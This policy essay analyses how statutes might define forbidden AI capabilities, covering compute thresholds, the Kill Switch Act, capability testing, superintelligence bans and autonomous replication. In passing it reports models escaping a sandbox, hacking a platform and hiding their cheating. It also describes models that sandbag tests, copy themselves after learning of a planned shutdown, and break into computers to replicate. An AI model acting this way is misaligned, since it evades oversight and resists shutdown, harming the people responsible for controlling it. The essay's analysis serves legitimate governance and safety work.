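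The American control on model weights was the only one of these rules to require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025 as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The bureau then announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the control didn't apply to weights freely available to the public. Like the control on hacking tools, it favoured developers who released a system publicly over those who kept it private.

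### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, measures computing in dollars. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the "prevailing market price" of cloud computing. The company must also earn at least $500 million a year from such technology and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The bill therefore excludes companies that only use their models internally, and may also exclude those that only publish weights.

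Covered companies would have to be able to shut down their systems and cut off users, and would have to report incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Incidents include interference with a shutdown, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include "loss-of-control" scenarios, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

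The bill doesn't specify the date for measuring the price. If cloud computing gets cheaper, a system that cost $120 million to develop might later cost $90 million and no longer meet the definition, even though the system hadn't changed. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, avoided this problem by using the price at the start of training, as a California State Assembly analysis explains.

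The exclusion for tests is a more serious problem. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so that evaluators don't create reportable incidents by doing their jobs. But this also excludes incidents in which a model hides an ability during the test meant to find it. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandboxed research environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the models were being tested at the time, OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which suggests that the exclusion ends when a model gets out, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

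The emergency power also depends on what a system has done, although the sponsors describe it as a power over systems that *can* cause catastrophic harm. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill partly as an answer to the June order against Anthropic's models. But the Secretary would first have to find that an incident had occurred, and a user coaxing exploit code out of a model may not count as one of the listed incidents. In late November, Lieu still wanted Congress to pass the bill before its session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

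### What a threshold of 10²⁶ misses after three years

If a modern AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. The Californian threshold is therefore similar in size to the $100 million in the federal bill.

If the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *f* each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ *f*³ in three years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that this requirement was falling by a factor of about four a year.

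| Rate of progress | Yearly factor | Factor after three years | Operations then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 | 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 | 23 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 64 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 | 147 | 6.8 × 10²³ |

At the central estimate, a developer could reach the original capability for about $6 million, even if chips got no cheaper. A law with its threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would not cover that developer or anyone else who spent between $6 million and $140 million. Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ would also exclude the $6 million model, unless the Commission designated it. These figures are uncertain. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using models released up to 2023, so their estimate doesn't cover newer methods of training models to reason and use tools.

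If the price of computing halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so the federal bill's dollar threshold would cover fewer models even as each operation became more useful. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations has the opposite drawback, because falling prices let smaller companies reach it. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that a computing threshold will probably soon cover both too much and too little.

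Developers also use a lot of computing after the original training run. In *reinforcement learning*, for example, a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its weights according to how well it did. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, shows that California counts this computing too. A developer who uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law applies. New York uses the same rule. The rule prevents developers from avoiding the law by shifting computing to later training, but it doesn't stop the drift. If both stages become more efficient at the central rate, the same model will need a total of only about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations after three years.

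Neither state counts the computing used to *run* a model. A smaller model can often match a larger one if it works longer on each problem or makes many attempts and keeps the best. If this replaces a tenfold increase in training, the central figure falls again, to 4.4 × 10²³ operations. Lowering the threshold doesn't really solve this, because weights that are harmless when run with little computing may be dangerous when run with more.

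Distillation has a similar effect because it can give a small model much of a larger one's ability. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act covered distilled copies of frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act omits this clause. The EU guidelines still count the larger model's computing when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model.

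### What a failed test proves

A *capability evaluation* tests whether a system can do a specified dangerous thing, rather than inferring it from the size of the training run. Existing laws use such tests cautiously. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets each developer choose its own.

A ban would need a common test, and a test can be much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it doesn't. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. After *n* failures and no successes, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below that value. Ten failures are consistent with a rate as high as about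 26%, a hundred with 3%, and a thousand with 0.3%. If the rate is 3%, someone who runs the model 200 times has a 99.8% chance of at least one success.

This confidence level means that a model with a higher success rate would fail every attempt less than 5% of the time. It is easy to confuse with a standard of proof, but it doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model is safe, because that chance also depends on what one believed before the test.

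A regulator should need at least some evidence that a model has succeeded at a banned task before a court finds against its developer. Otherwise, the ruling could rest on an arbitrary starting assumption. Suppose a law bans models that succeed more than 1% of the time, and a judge starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 50 failures and no successes, the chance that the true rate is above 1% is still 0.99⁵¹, or about 60%. In a civil case, a regulator usually has to show that its claim is more likely than not, so it would win even though the model had never succeeded. After 100 failures, the chance is 36% and the regulator would lose. It takes about 300 failures to bring the chance below 5%.

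In a criminal case, the prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model has the banned ability. If the law bans any model that can do the task at all, one well-recorded, unaided success could be enough. One success proves little if the law instead sets a maximum success rate. Suppose the limit is 5% and a model succeeds in 9 of 100 attempts. A model whose true rate was exactly 5% would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so the defence could argue that there is reasonable doubt.

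A licensing system can require the developer to show that the model lacks the ability. The developer then has to run enough tests to bring the 3/*n* limit down to an acceptable success rate. The statute should state that rate, since no finite number of tests can establish that it is zero.

Drink-driving laws make it an offence to drive above a measured alcohol level, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove the driver was impaired. Similarly, a statute could forbid a company to run a model that has exceeded a set score on an official test. The company would know the result, so the mental element would be easy to prove. But a company might train a model to fail the official test while it could still do similar tasks. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that measures degrade when people optimise for them, and that oversight must detect this instead of just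 replacing one test after another. Evaluators could keep some tasks secret, but it would be unfair to punish a company for a result it couldn't foresee, so liability should begin only after the evaluator has told the company the result.

### How much effort the testers make

The formula for *n* failures assumes that the attempts are independent. If a faulty tool stops a model from opening a web page, 300 failures may provide little more information than one. Recent models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and repeating the test does not correct for a model that deliberately fails every time.

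Even a genuine failure on a capability test shows only that the model failed with the software used in that test. Evaluators connect a model to other software that lets it run commands, keep notes and retry after mistakes. Suppose a task requires ten steps and the model has an independent 50% chance of completing each one. It will finish the task in 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of attempts, so a hundred attempts will probably all fail. If better software raises the chance per step to 80%, the same model with the same weights will finish 11% of its attempts, and at 95% per step it will finish 60%. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the model failed a hundred times, and an outsider with better software could make it succeed a few months later.

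A law should therefore specify the tools, time and computing power allowed in each test, the number of attempts, and whether testers may retrain a model that refuses. It should also require new tests when much better tools appear. Recording partial success would give earlier warning, because a model that completes eight of ten steps is closer to the forbidden ability than one that fails at the start. The law could then set the trigger below full success, though this would cover some models that never become dangerous.

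The developer has the best access to the model and often the most skill, but it profits when a test finds no dangerous capability. A government laboratory or an accredited outsider has less reason to stop early, though it may lack the money or the access to try as hard as a determined criminal would. A sensible compromise is to let developers test first and have outsiders repeat the most important tests with the same access to the model. If an outsider finds a dangerous capability that the developer did not, the outsider's result should count for more, since it shows that the developer's test missed something.

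### Who updates the number

California fixed its threshold in the statute. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Leaving changes to the legislature gives developers certainty and keeps the decision with elected politicians, but it's slow. If the legislature acts on the department's first recommendations and the change takes effect in January 2028, 27 months will have passed since the governor signed the law. At the central rate of progress, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations when the law was signed will by then need about 10²⁵.

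The department's instructions may also move the threshold in the wrong direction for a ban on a particular capability. The department has to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", which usually means raising the threshold as the largest models grow. That suits a law about new and poorly understood systems, but a dangerous capability doesn't become harmless because newer models can do more. The statute itself states that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

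Agencies can act faster than legislatures. The EU act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when technical progress makes this necessary, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the member states. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days, and then every year. The bill lists factors to consider but adds any others that the Secretary "determines relevant", and it sets no upper or lower limit, so a hostile official could write a definition that targets one company.

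Delegation doesn't guarantee speed either. US agencies normally have to take public comments and wait 30 days before a new rule takes effect, although they can sometimes issue an interim rule immediately. After the Commerce Department restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia sold modified versions in China that were just within the limits, and the department didn't restrict those until October 2023. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she would control any redesigned chip "the very next day". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the assumption behind such efforts, that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking. That objection is fair for rewriting a whole law every year, but weaker for changing one number by a known method.

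If the number defines a crime, delegation also lets officials decide what is criminal. American courts have allowed this within limits. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs. The law required him to find an imminent hazard to public safety, consider specified evidence and give notice. The ban expired unless officials completed the ordinary procedure. An AI statute could copy these safeguards, which the Kill Switch Act mostly lacks.

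SB 1047 would have combined the approaches. The bill set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and $100 million until 2027, when a new agency would have begun setting the number of operations but the $100 million minimum would have stayed. Developers would have had a clear rule at the start, but the agency couldn't have covered a dangerous model that cost $6 million, however low it set the number of operations.

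A better combination would use computing only to decide who has to test. Developers can estimate computing before training, and outsiders can check it, two of the qualities that California tells its Department of Technology to look for. The statute would name the forbidden capability, and an agency would update the tests and move the computing threshold within a fixed range. A mistake in the threshold would then make a developer run an unnecessary test, but it wouldn't make anyone a criminal. The range would also become outdated. If the agency could lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations, it would reach the lower limit in about four and a half years at the central rate of progress, so the legislature would have to review the range before then.

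## Bans defined by general ability or by catastrophe

Some legislators want to ban the outcome they fear rather than list the capabilities that might lead to it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Superintelligence* usually means an AI system that is better than people at almost every kind of thinking. The bill would ban it permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison penalty with the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and say companies would face "the corporate death penalty".

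The bill would also pause work on models above a computing threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It has little chance of passing in the current Congress and will lapse in January 2027 if it doesn't. But Casar wants the next Congress to take up part of it, so its definitions may appear in a later bill.

### Matching people "across a broad range of domains or tasks"

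The summary defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition is banned. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and the second covers systems that could disempower humanity.

The published bill seems narrower than the summary. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill as covering systems that beat human performance in *most* domains or tasks. Under that definition, a system has to beat people rather than match them, and has to do so in more domains or tasks.

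Under both definitions, the result depends on which humans the system is compared with. Suppose a court lists 100 kinds of mental work and finds that a model beats a typical adult at 85 of them and a leading specialist at 35. The model meets both definitions if the standard is the typical adult. If it is the specialist, the model doesn't beat people at most tasks, but 35 kinds of work may still count as "a broad range". The result also depends on how the list divides up work. A model that is good at programming will score better if the court counts programming as ten domains and nursing as one.

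The strongest models on sale in late 2026 probably already meet the summary's definition. They write software, translate, do advanced mathematics and answer medical questions better than a typical adult and often as well as a specialist. If the typical adult is the standard, they may meet the bill's narrower definition too. The sponsors don't seem to want this result. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A judge might therefore choose a higher standard, but a developer couldn't know which one in advance.

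A drafter could remove most of this vagueness by naming the comparison group, the tasks and the required scores. But the definition would still measure general ability, which is a poor proxy for danger. It would ban a model that is excellent at law, translation and accounting but can't act without supervision, and allow one that excels at designing viruses but is mediocre at nearly everything else.

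### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The summary also covers systems that don't yet have these abilities but "can easily be modified" to have them. Without this phrase, a developer could release a system just short of the banned abilities and let customers add them.

American gun law has long used similar wording. A 1994 ban on large magazines covered those that someone could "readily" convert to hold more than ten rounds. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms. The Court noted that a person built a working gun from one such kit in about 21 minutes, having never seen the kit before. Under the rule, officials consider the time, skill, equipment and expense that a conversion requires. These factors work because people know what the finished gun will do and roughly how to build it.

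People often learn what a modification to an AI model can achieve only by trying it. In September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of its model Qwen2.5. The following January, researchers at Berkeley trained a version of it further for about $450. The resulting model performed about as well on several mathematics and programming tests as o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had introduced four months earlier.

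Suppose a law had banned any model that people could easily modify to match o1-preview. When Alibaba published Qwen2.5, nobody could have said with confidence whether it was legal. By January anyone could have shown that it was illegal, although the file hadn't changed and Alibaba couldn't recall the copies. If the law also banned possession, everyone who had downloaded the file would have been breaking the law because of somebody else's discovery.

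A statute could avoid this by counting only modifications that cost less than a stated sum and use methods publicly known on the release date. Developers could then check a model before publishing it. The law wouldn't cover techniques discovered later, but it would be hard to justify punishing a developer for those. The phrase causes less trouble for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer controls who can modify it and can withdraw it if a new technique appears.

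### The power to disempower humanity

The other definition describes the danger more directly, covering systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". But a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that a system meets this definition. Conclusive proof would require the system to take power from humanity, and by then there might be no court to hear the case. Before that, each side would call experts to argue about what the system could do in a situation that has never occurred.

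The escape of OpenAI's models and their attack on Hugging Face show how such an argument might go. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to their assignment, and that they tried to hide their cheating and coordination. Two experts could honestly disagree about what this shows. One could call it early evidence of an ability to escape human control, and the other could reply that cheating on a test is far from overthrowing a government. A jury would have no similar cases to help it decide between them.

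Whether a system meets the definition also depends on what people connect it to, as with any capability test. The definition doesn't specify whether a court should assume an isolated model or one with control of bank accounts, laboratories and thousands of computers.

The summary then lowers the threshold by counting "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as disempowering humanity. *Undermining* could cover a system that writes effective propaganda, or even one that helps a journalist expose official misconduct. Press accounts of the bill itself give a definition that refers to destroying or disempowering humanity and doesn't mention the government. That definition is better, but it is no easier to prove that a system meets it.

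The bill's mental element would also give companies a good reason to stop publishing their risk assessments. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The heads of several leading AI companies have publicly warned that AI could be catastrophic, so a prosecutor could quote those warnings to show that they saw the risk. A developer who had never written down any such worry would be harder to convict.

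### Precursors that are too broad

Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that the bill lists six of these, and that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

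Reason argues that the bill would therefore ban the leading models already in use. This seems right, at least on a literal reading. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The ban may also cover much simpler systems. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, and a spam filter modifies its own functions when it learns from messages users mark as junk. Neither is a meaningful step towards superintelligence, but the bill lists both characteristics and doesn't seem to require a dangerous degree of either.

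Representative Brad Sherman went further in an amendment to a House bill of more than a thousand pages. Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed to widen an existing definition to include any AI process that "may possess" at least one of a series of features. They include:

- the capability to threaten the continuity of government or cause a widespread loss of human control;
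- "indicator properties" of self-awareness, such as keeping and using "an internal model of itself over time";
- indicator properties of ambition, which include hacking, recursive self-improvement and deception "to achieve uncontrollable goals";
- self-preservation as a strategy, or avoiding shutdown.

A warehouse robot keeps an internal model of itself, because it has to track its position and joint angles. The alternative indicator, "self referencing consciousness", has no accepted test. Sherman probably took the term "indicator properties" from research on consciousness, where scientists weigh long lists of such properties together. They treat a single indicator as weak evidence, but the amendment covers any system that *may* have even one. Self-awareness is also a strange thing to regulate here, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be dangerous.

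Avoiding shutdown is the most promising item on Sherman's list. Evaluators can tell a system that they are about to turn it off, give it a way to interfere, and record what it does. The amendment's wording here, "instrumental goal presentation", seems to be a typo for "instrumental goal preservation".

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence more narrowly. It uses much the same language as Sanders and Casar about matching human performance, but a system must also be able to work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, and potentially to change itself in ways that could escape human control. Sanders and Casar's summary treats the comparison with humans as sufficient, which makes its definition very broad.

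Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also relies less on its definition of superintelligence. According to Congress Docket's summary, the Department of Energy would test advanced models, develop ways to contain them and help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, but the duty to take part depends on the amount of computing used in training. The definition mainly determines what officials study, so some vagueness is tolerable.

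### Whether a ban has to name measurable precursors

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, criticised bans defined by catastrophe in 2025. Campaigners often ask for a ban on AI that could cause human extinction. Hernandez argued that lawyers can't apply such a ban before the harm happens, when it would still be useful. A company's lawyers will look for loopholes, and a vague text gives them many. She wanted the law to name measurable capabilities that come before the catastrophe. Her examples, offered only as illustrations, were autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception.

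One critic replied that a campaign slogan doesn't need the precision of a statute. The 1994 "assault weapons" ban, for example, had a simple name, and legislators supplied the details. Hernandez agreed that campaigners can use simple language, but said they must have something specific to offer when a legislator asks what to prohibit. Another critic pointed out that many proposed bans already use limits on computing or chips, and Hernandez conceded that she had overstated how many rely on extinction alone.

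An objection that is harder to answer is that a precise list can name the wrong things. The 1994 law named particular guns and features, but critics complain that many of those features affected how a rifle looked more than how deadly it was. Powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. Nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence, so a list of precursors may miss the one that matters. One of Hernandez's critics therefore wanted governments to ban a long list of methods, along with any new method that leads to the same result, and to enforce the ban as seriously as they enforce limits on nuclear weapons. Hernandez thought such a ban would fail because companies would lobby to weaken it and then exploit whatever was left unclear.

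Hernandez is right about criminal law, where a defendant needs to know what is forbidden. But naming a precursor doesn't make it measurable. Until someone specifies a test, "systematic deception" from her list is about as hard to measure as "deceive humans" in the Sanders and Casar bill. Her critics are right that any list will have gaps, which a legislature has to fill some other way.

### What nuclear treaties actually ban

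Hernandez argued that nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned concrete precursors, but only one of the four figures she gave corresponds to a treaty ban.

| Figure | Source | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-yield tests | Test ban treaty of 1996, which is not in force | Would ban every nuclear explosion, though the text gives no figure for yield |
| 8 kg of plutonium | International Atomic Energy Agency | Helps inspectors decide how much missing material matters |
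| 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | International Atomic Energy Agency | Same |
| A missile that carries 500 kg for 300 km | Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement | Tells governments which exports they should normally refuse |

The agency calls 8 kg of plutonium a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors use it to plan their checks so that they would notice if that much went missing, not to limit what a country may own. Japan has no nuclear weapons and lawfully owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, or over 5,000 significant quantities.

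The main prohibition is in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most of its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons but doesn't define them. The inspection system uses numerical thresholds. This history supports using measurable precursors to trigger inspections more than using them to define what is illegal. It is only a partial precedent for banning superintelligence, though, because governments can agree on what a nuclear weapon is without much help from a definition.

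*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out an example treaty to stop countries from building superintelligence before they can do so safely, and describes ways to find existing AI chips and monitor them. Inspectors can count chips even if people disagree about exactly when a system becomes superintelligent.

### A purpose test with lists and inspectors

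The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is better evidence that a broad ban can work. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and amount fit that purpose. The convention therefore lets a waterworks store chlorine to disinfect drinking water but prohibits an army from putting it in bombs.

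The convention adds three lists of chemicals, called *schedules*. They determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may check, but they don't define what is banned. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use, is on the strictest list. A country may hold no more than one tonne of all the chemicals on that list combined, and only for permitted purposes such as research. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics, so it is on the least strict list.

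The general ban covers chemicals that the convention's lists miss. Chlorine isn't listed, but using it as a weapon violates the ban. International investigators reported in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Also in 2018, attackers in England used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The convention's members didn't add Novichoks to the lists until 2019, but using one as a weapon was already illegal.

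By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. However, Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Even so, the convention's record looks better than that of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has a similar purpose test but no schedules or inspectors. The Soviet Union joined that treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Inspection may not explain the whole difference, because germs are also easier to hide than tonnes of gas.

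A purpose test can still be too broad in a criminal court. American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention because she had put irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law didn't cover such an ordinary local crime, though three of the nine justices thought its words plainly did.

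The purpose test would work as badly for AI as the German test does for hacking tools. Nobody needs ten tonnes of sarin for research, so the amount is good evidence of a bad purpose. But a company that builds a superintelligent system will say, probably sincerely, that it wants to cure diseases.

A general rule is more useful when combined with specific lists. A statute could state that it aims to prevent systems that escape human control, and then attach a schedule of capabilities, each with an official test. Criminal penalties would apply only to scheduled capabilities. If a system seemed dangerous but had no scheduled capability, an agency could ask a court for a temporary order to stop work on it, and then decide whether to change the schedule. Experts would still disagree about the risk, but a mistaken order would delay a project instead of sending someone to prison.

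### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union already has an AI ban that depends partly on harmful effects. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes "significant harm" or is reasonably likely to cause it. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. Neither ban requires bad intent, because the effect of distorting behaviour is enough. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

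"Significant harm" is about as vague as "a broad range of domains". In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of its examples is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run scams. The guidelines aren't binding, but they make the test workable because officials and judges have long experience with fraud and unfair selling. They can look at similar cases to estimate whether a new system is likely to cost people money, but no such cases exist for the disempowerment of humanity. Article 5 requires a particular technique as well as a harm, so a company with an honest product has some idea of what to avoid.

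There is little record yet of how the harm test works in practice. Fines became available only in August 2025, and many member states were late in appointing the authorities that impose them. Several other bans in Article 5 avoid the difficulty by naming a practice without mentioning harm. For example, companies may not build facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and employers generally may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions.

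The Commission must review the list of banned practices every year. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed adding to Article 5 a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. Such images cause significant harm, but the existing ban covers only harm that results from manipulating or exploiting someone into a decision, and the victims of these images usually haven't made one.

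## Drafting a ban on autonomous replication

Autonomous replication was one of the precursors that Hernandez wanted the law to name. It looks easier to define than manipulation or superintelligence, because an AI system either has set up a running copy of itself without a human directing that copy or it hasn't. Scientists, ministers and campaigners have all proposed limits on it since 2024, but they were writing declarations, so they didn't have to settle what counts as a copy or whose permission makes one acceptable.

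### What the existing wordings leave open

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on several *red lines*, limits that AI systems should never cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Two months later, ministers from more than twenty countries meeting in Seoul named autonomous replication without explicit human approval or permission as a possible source of severe risk, but they didn't propose a ban.

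In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign asked governments to agree on enforceable limits, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. One of the campaign's examples was a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The shortest version, in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* by members of its council on AI, is that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves".

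Computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai needed a more exact definition for their experiments. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as an AI system autonomously creating "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality, on a device it has access to. "Separated" means that the copy keeps running if the original stops.

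| Wording | Copy of what? | Onto whose machine? | What must a human do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS (Beijing) | Exact copies, and new systems "of similar or greater abilities" | Not stated | Approve and assist |
| Seoul ministers | Not stated | Not stated | Approve or permit |
| Global Call example | Not stated | Not stated | Authorise |
| World Economic Forum | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, beyond "autonomously" |
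| Pan and colleagues | A running system with the same functionality | Any machine the system can reach | May ask for the copy, but not help |

None of the four policy texts specifies *whose* approval counts. If a hacker tells his model to copy itself onto a hospital's computers, a human has explicitly approved the copying. On a literal reading, the Seoul and Global Call wordings don't cover him. The Beijing wording covers him only if the model does the work without his help.

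In a statute, the Beijing wording would also forbid harmless uses of an agent. Suppose a programmer rents a server and tells a model to install itself there. She has approved the copy but hasn't assisted, because the model did all the work, so the copy would be illegal. The scientists probably wrote "and assistance" to keep people involved in each step.

The World Economic Forum article refers to "unauthorized self-replication" in its introduction and to autonomous copying in its list of examples. A company may well authorise an agent to copy itself autonomously on the company's own servers, so a drafter has to choose which of the two to ban. The Fudan definition doesn't mention permission. That makes sense in an experiment that measures ability, but a system can also have "access" to a machine through a stolen password.

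### What the experiments found

Pan and colleagues tested 32 AI systems, each combining a model with software that let it operate a computer. They mainly used models with published weights, because a copy that depended on a developer's servers would stop when the developer switched them off. They asked each system to replicate itself without giving it a procedure, and let it try ten times in a contained environment. They counted an attempt as a success only if the copy was running and answered queries.

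Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. One system with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights) succeeded in one attempt out of ten, and a model of that size can run on a personal computer. The success rate reached seven in ten at 123 billion parameters. In an earlier paper (December 2024), the Fudan group tested two models, which succeeded in five and nine attempts out of ten. Some of the 21 systems that failed may also have had the ability, since ten failures can't rule it out.

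These results came from an easy version of the task, in which the systems already had a route to the target machine and the researchers had told them to replicate. The group also reports cases in which a system copied itself without being told to, after it learned during other work that people planned to shut it down. Those cases matter more for safety, but there are too few to give a good estimate of how often this would happen.

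Other testers had reached less alarming conclusions by setting harder or more varied tasks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their models on separate steps of replication and judged the risk to be low. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, whose 20 families of tasks included obtaining money and computers as well as copying weights. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. But the models struggled to pass identity checks and keep a copy running for long, and the institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating in the real world.

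That conclusion is now out of date. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that models had broken into test computers, installed working copies there and continued from those copies to new targets. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller Chinese model, each succeeded in 33%. Outside testers don't have Claude's weights, so Claude was presumably installing some other model. A drafter has to decide whether installing a different model counts as replication.

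### Banning the ability or the act

The Beijing and Global Call wordings would ban systems that are *able* to replicate. A law worded this way would have outlawed at least some models that anyone could download in 2025, including copies already on people's laptops.

The ability to replicate is also hard to separate from useful abilities. For an AI system, setting up a copy of itself on a machine it can already reach is much like installing any other large program, and companies pay for agents that can do that. Pan and colleagues found that success at replication rose with a model's general ability. A legislature that banned this ability would come close to banning competent programming agents. It could instead ban only models that can break into a computer and copy themselves there, but Palisade's results suggest that even that ban would cover a small model.

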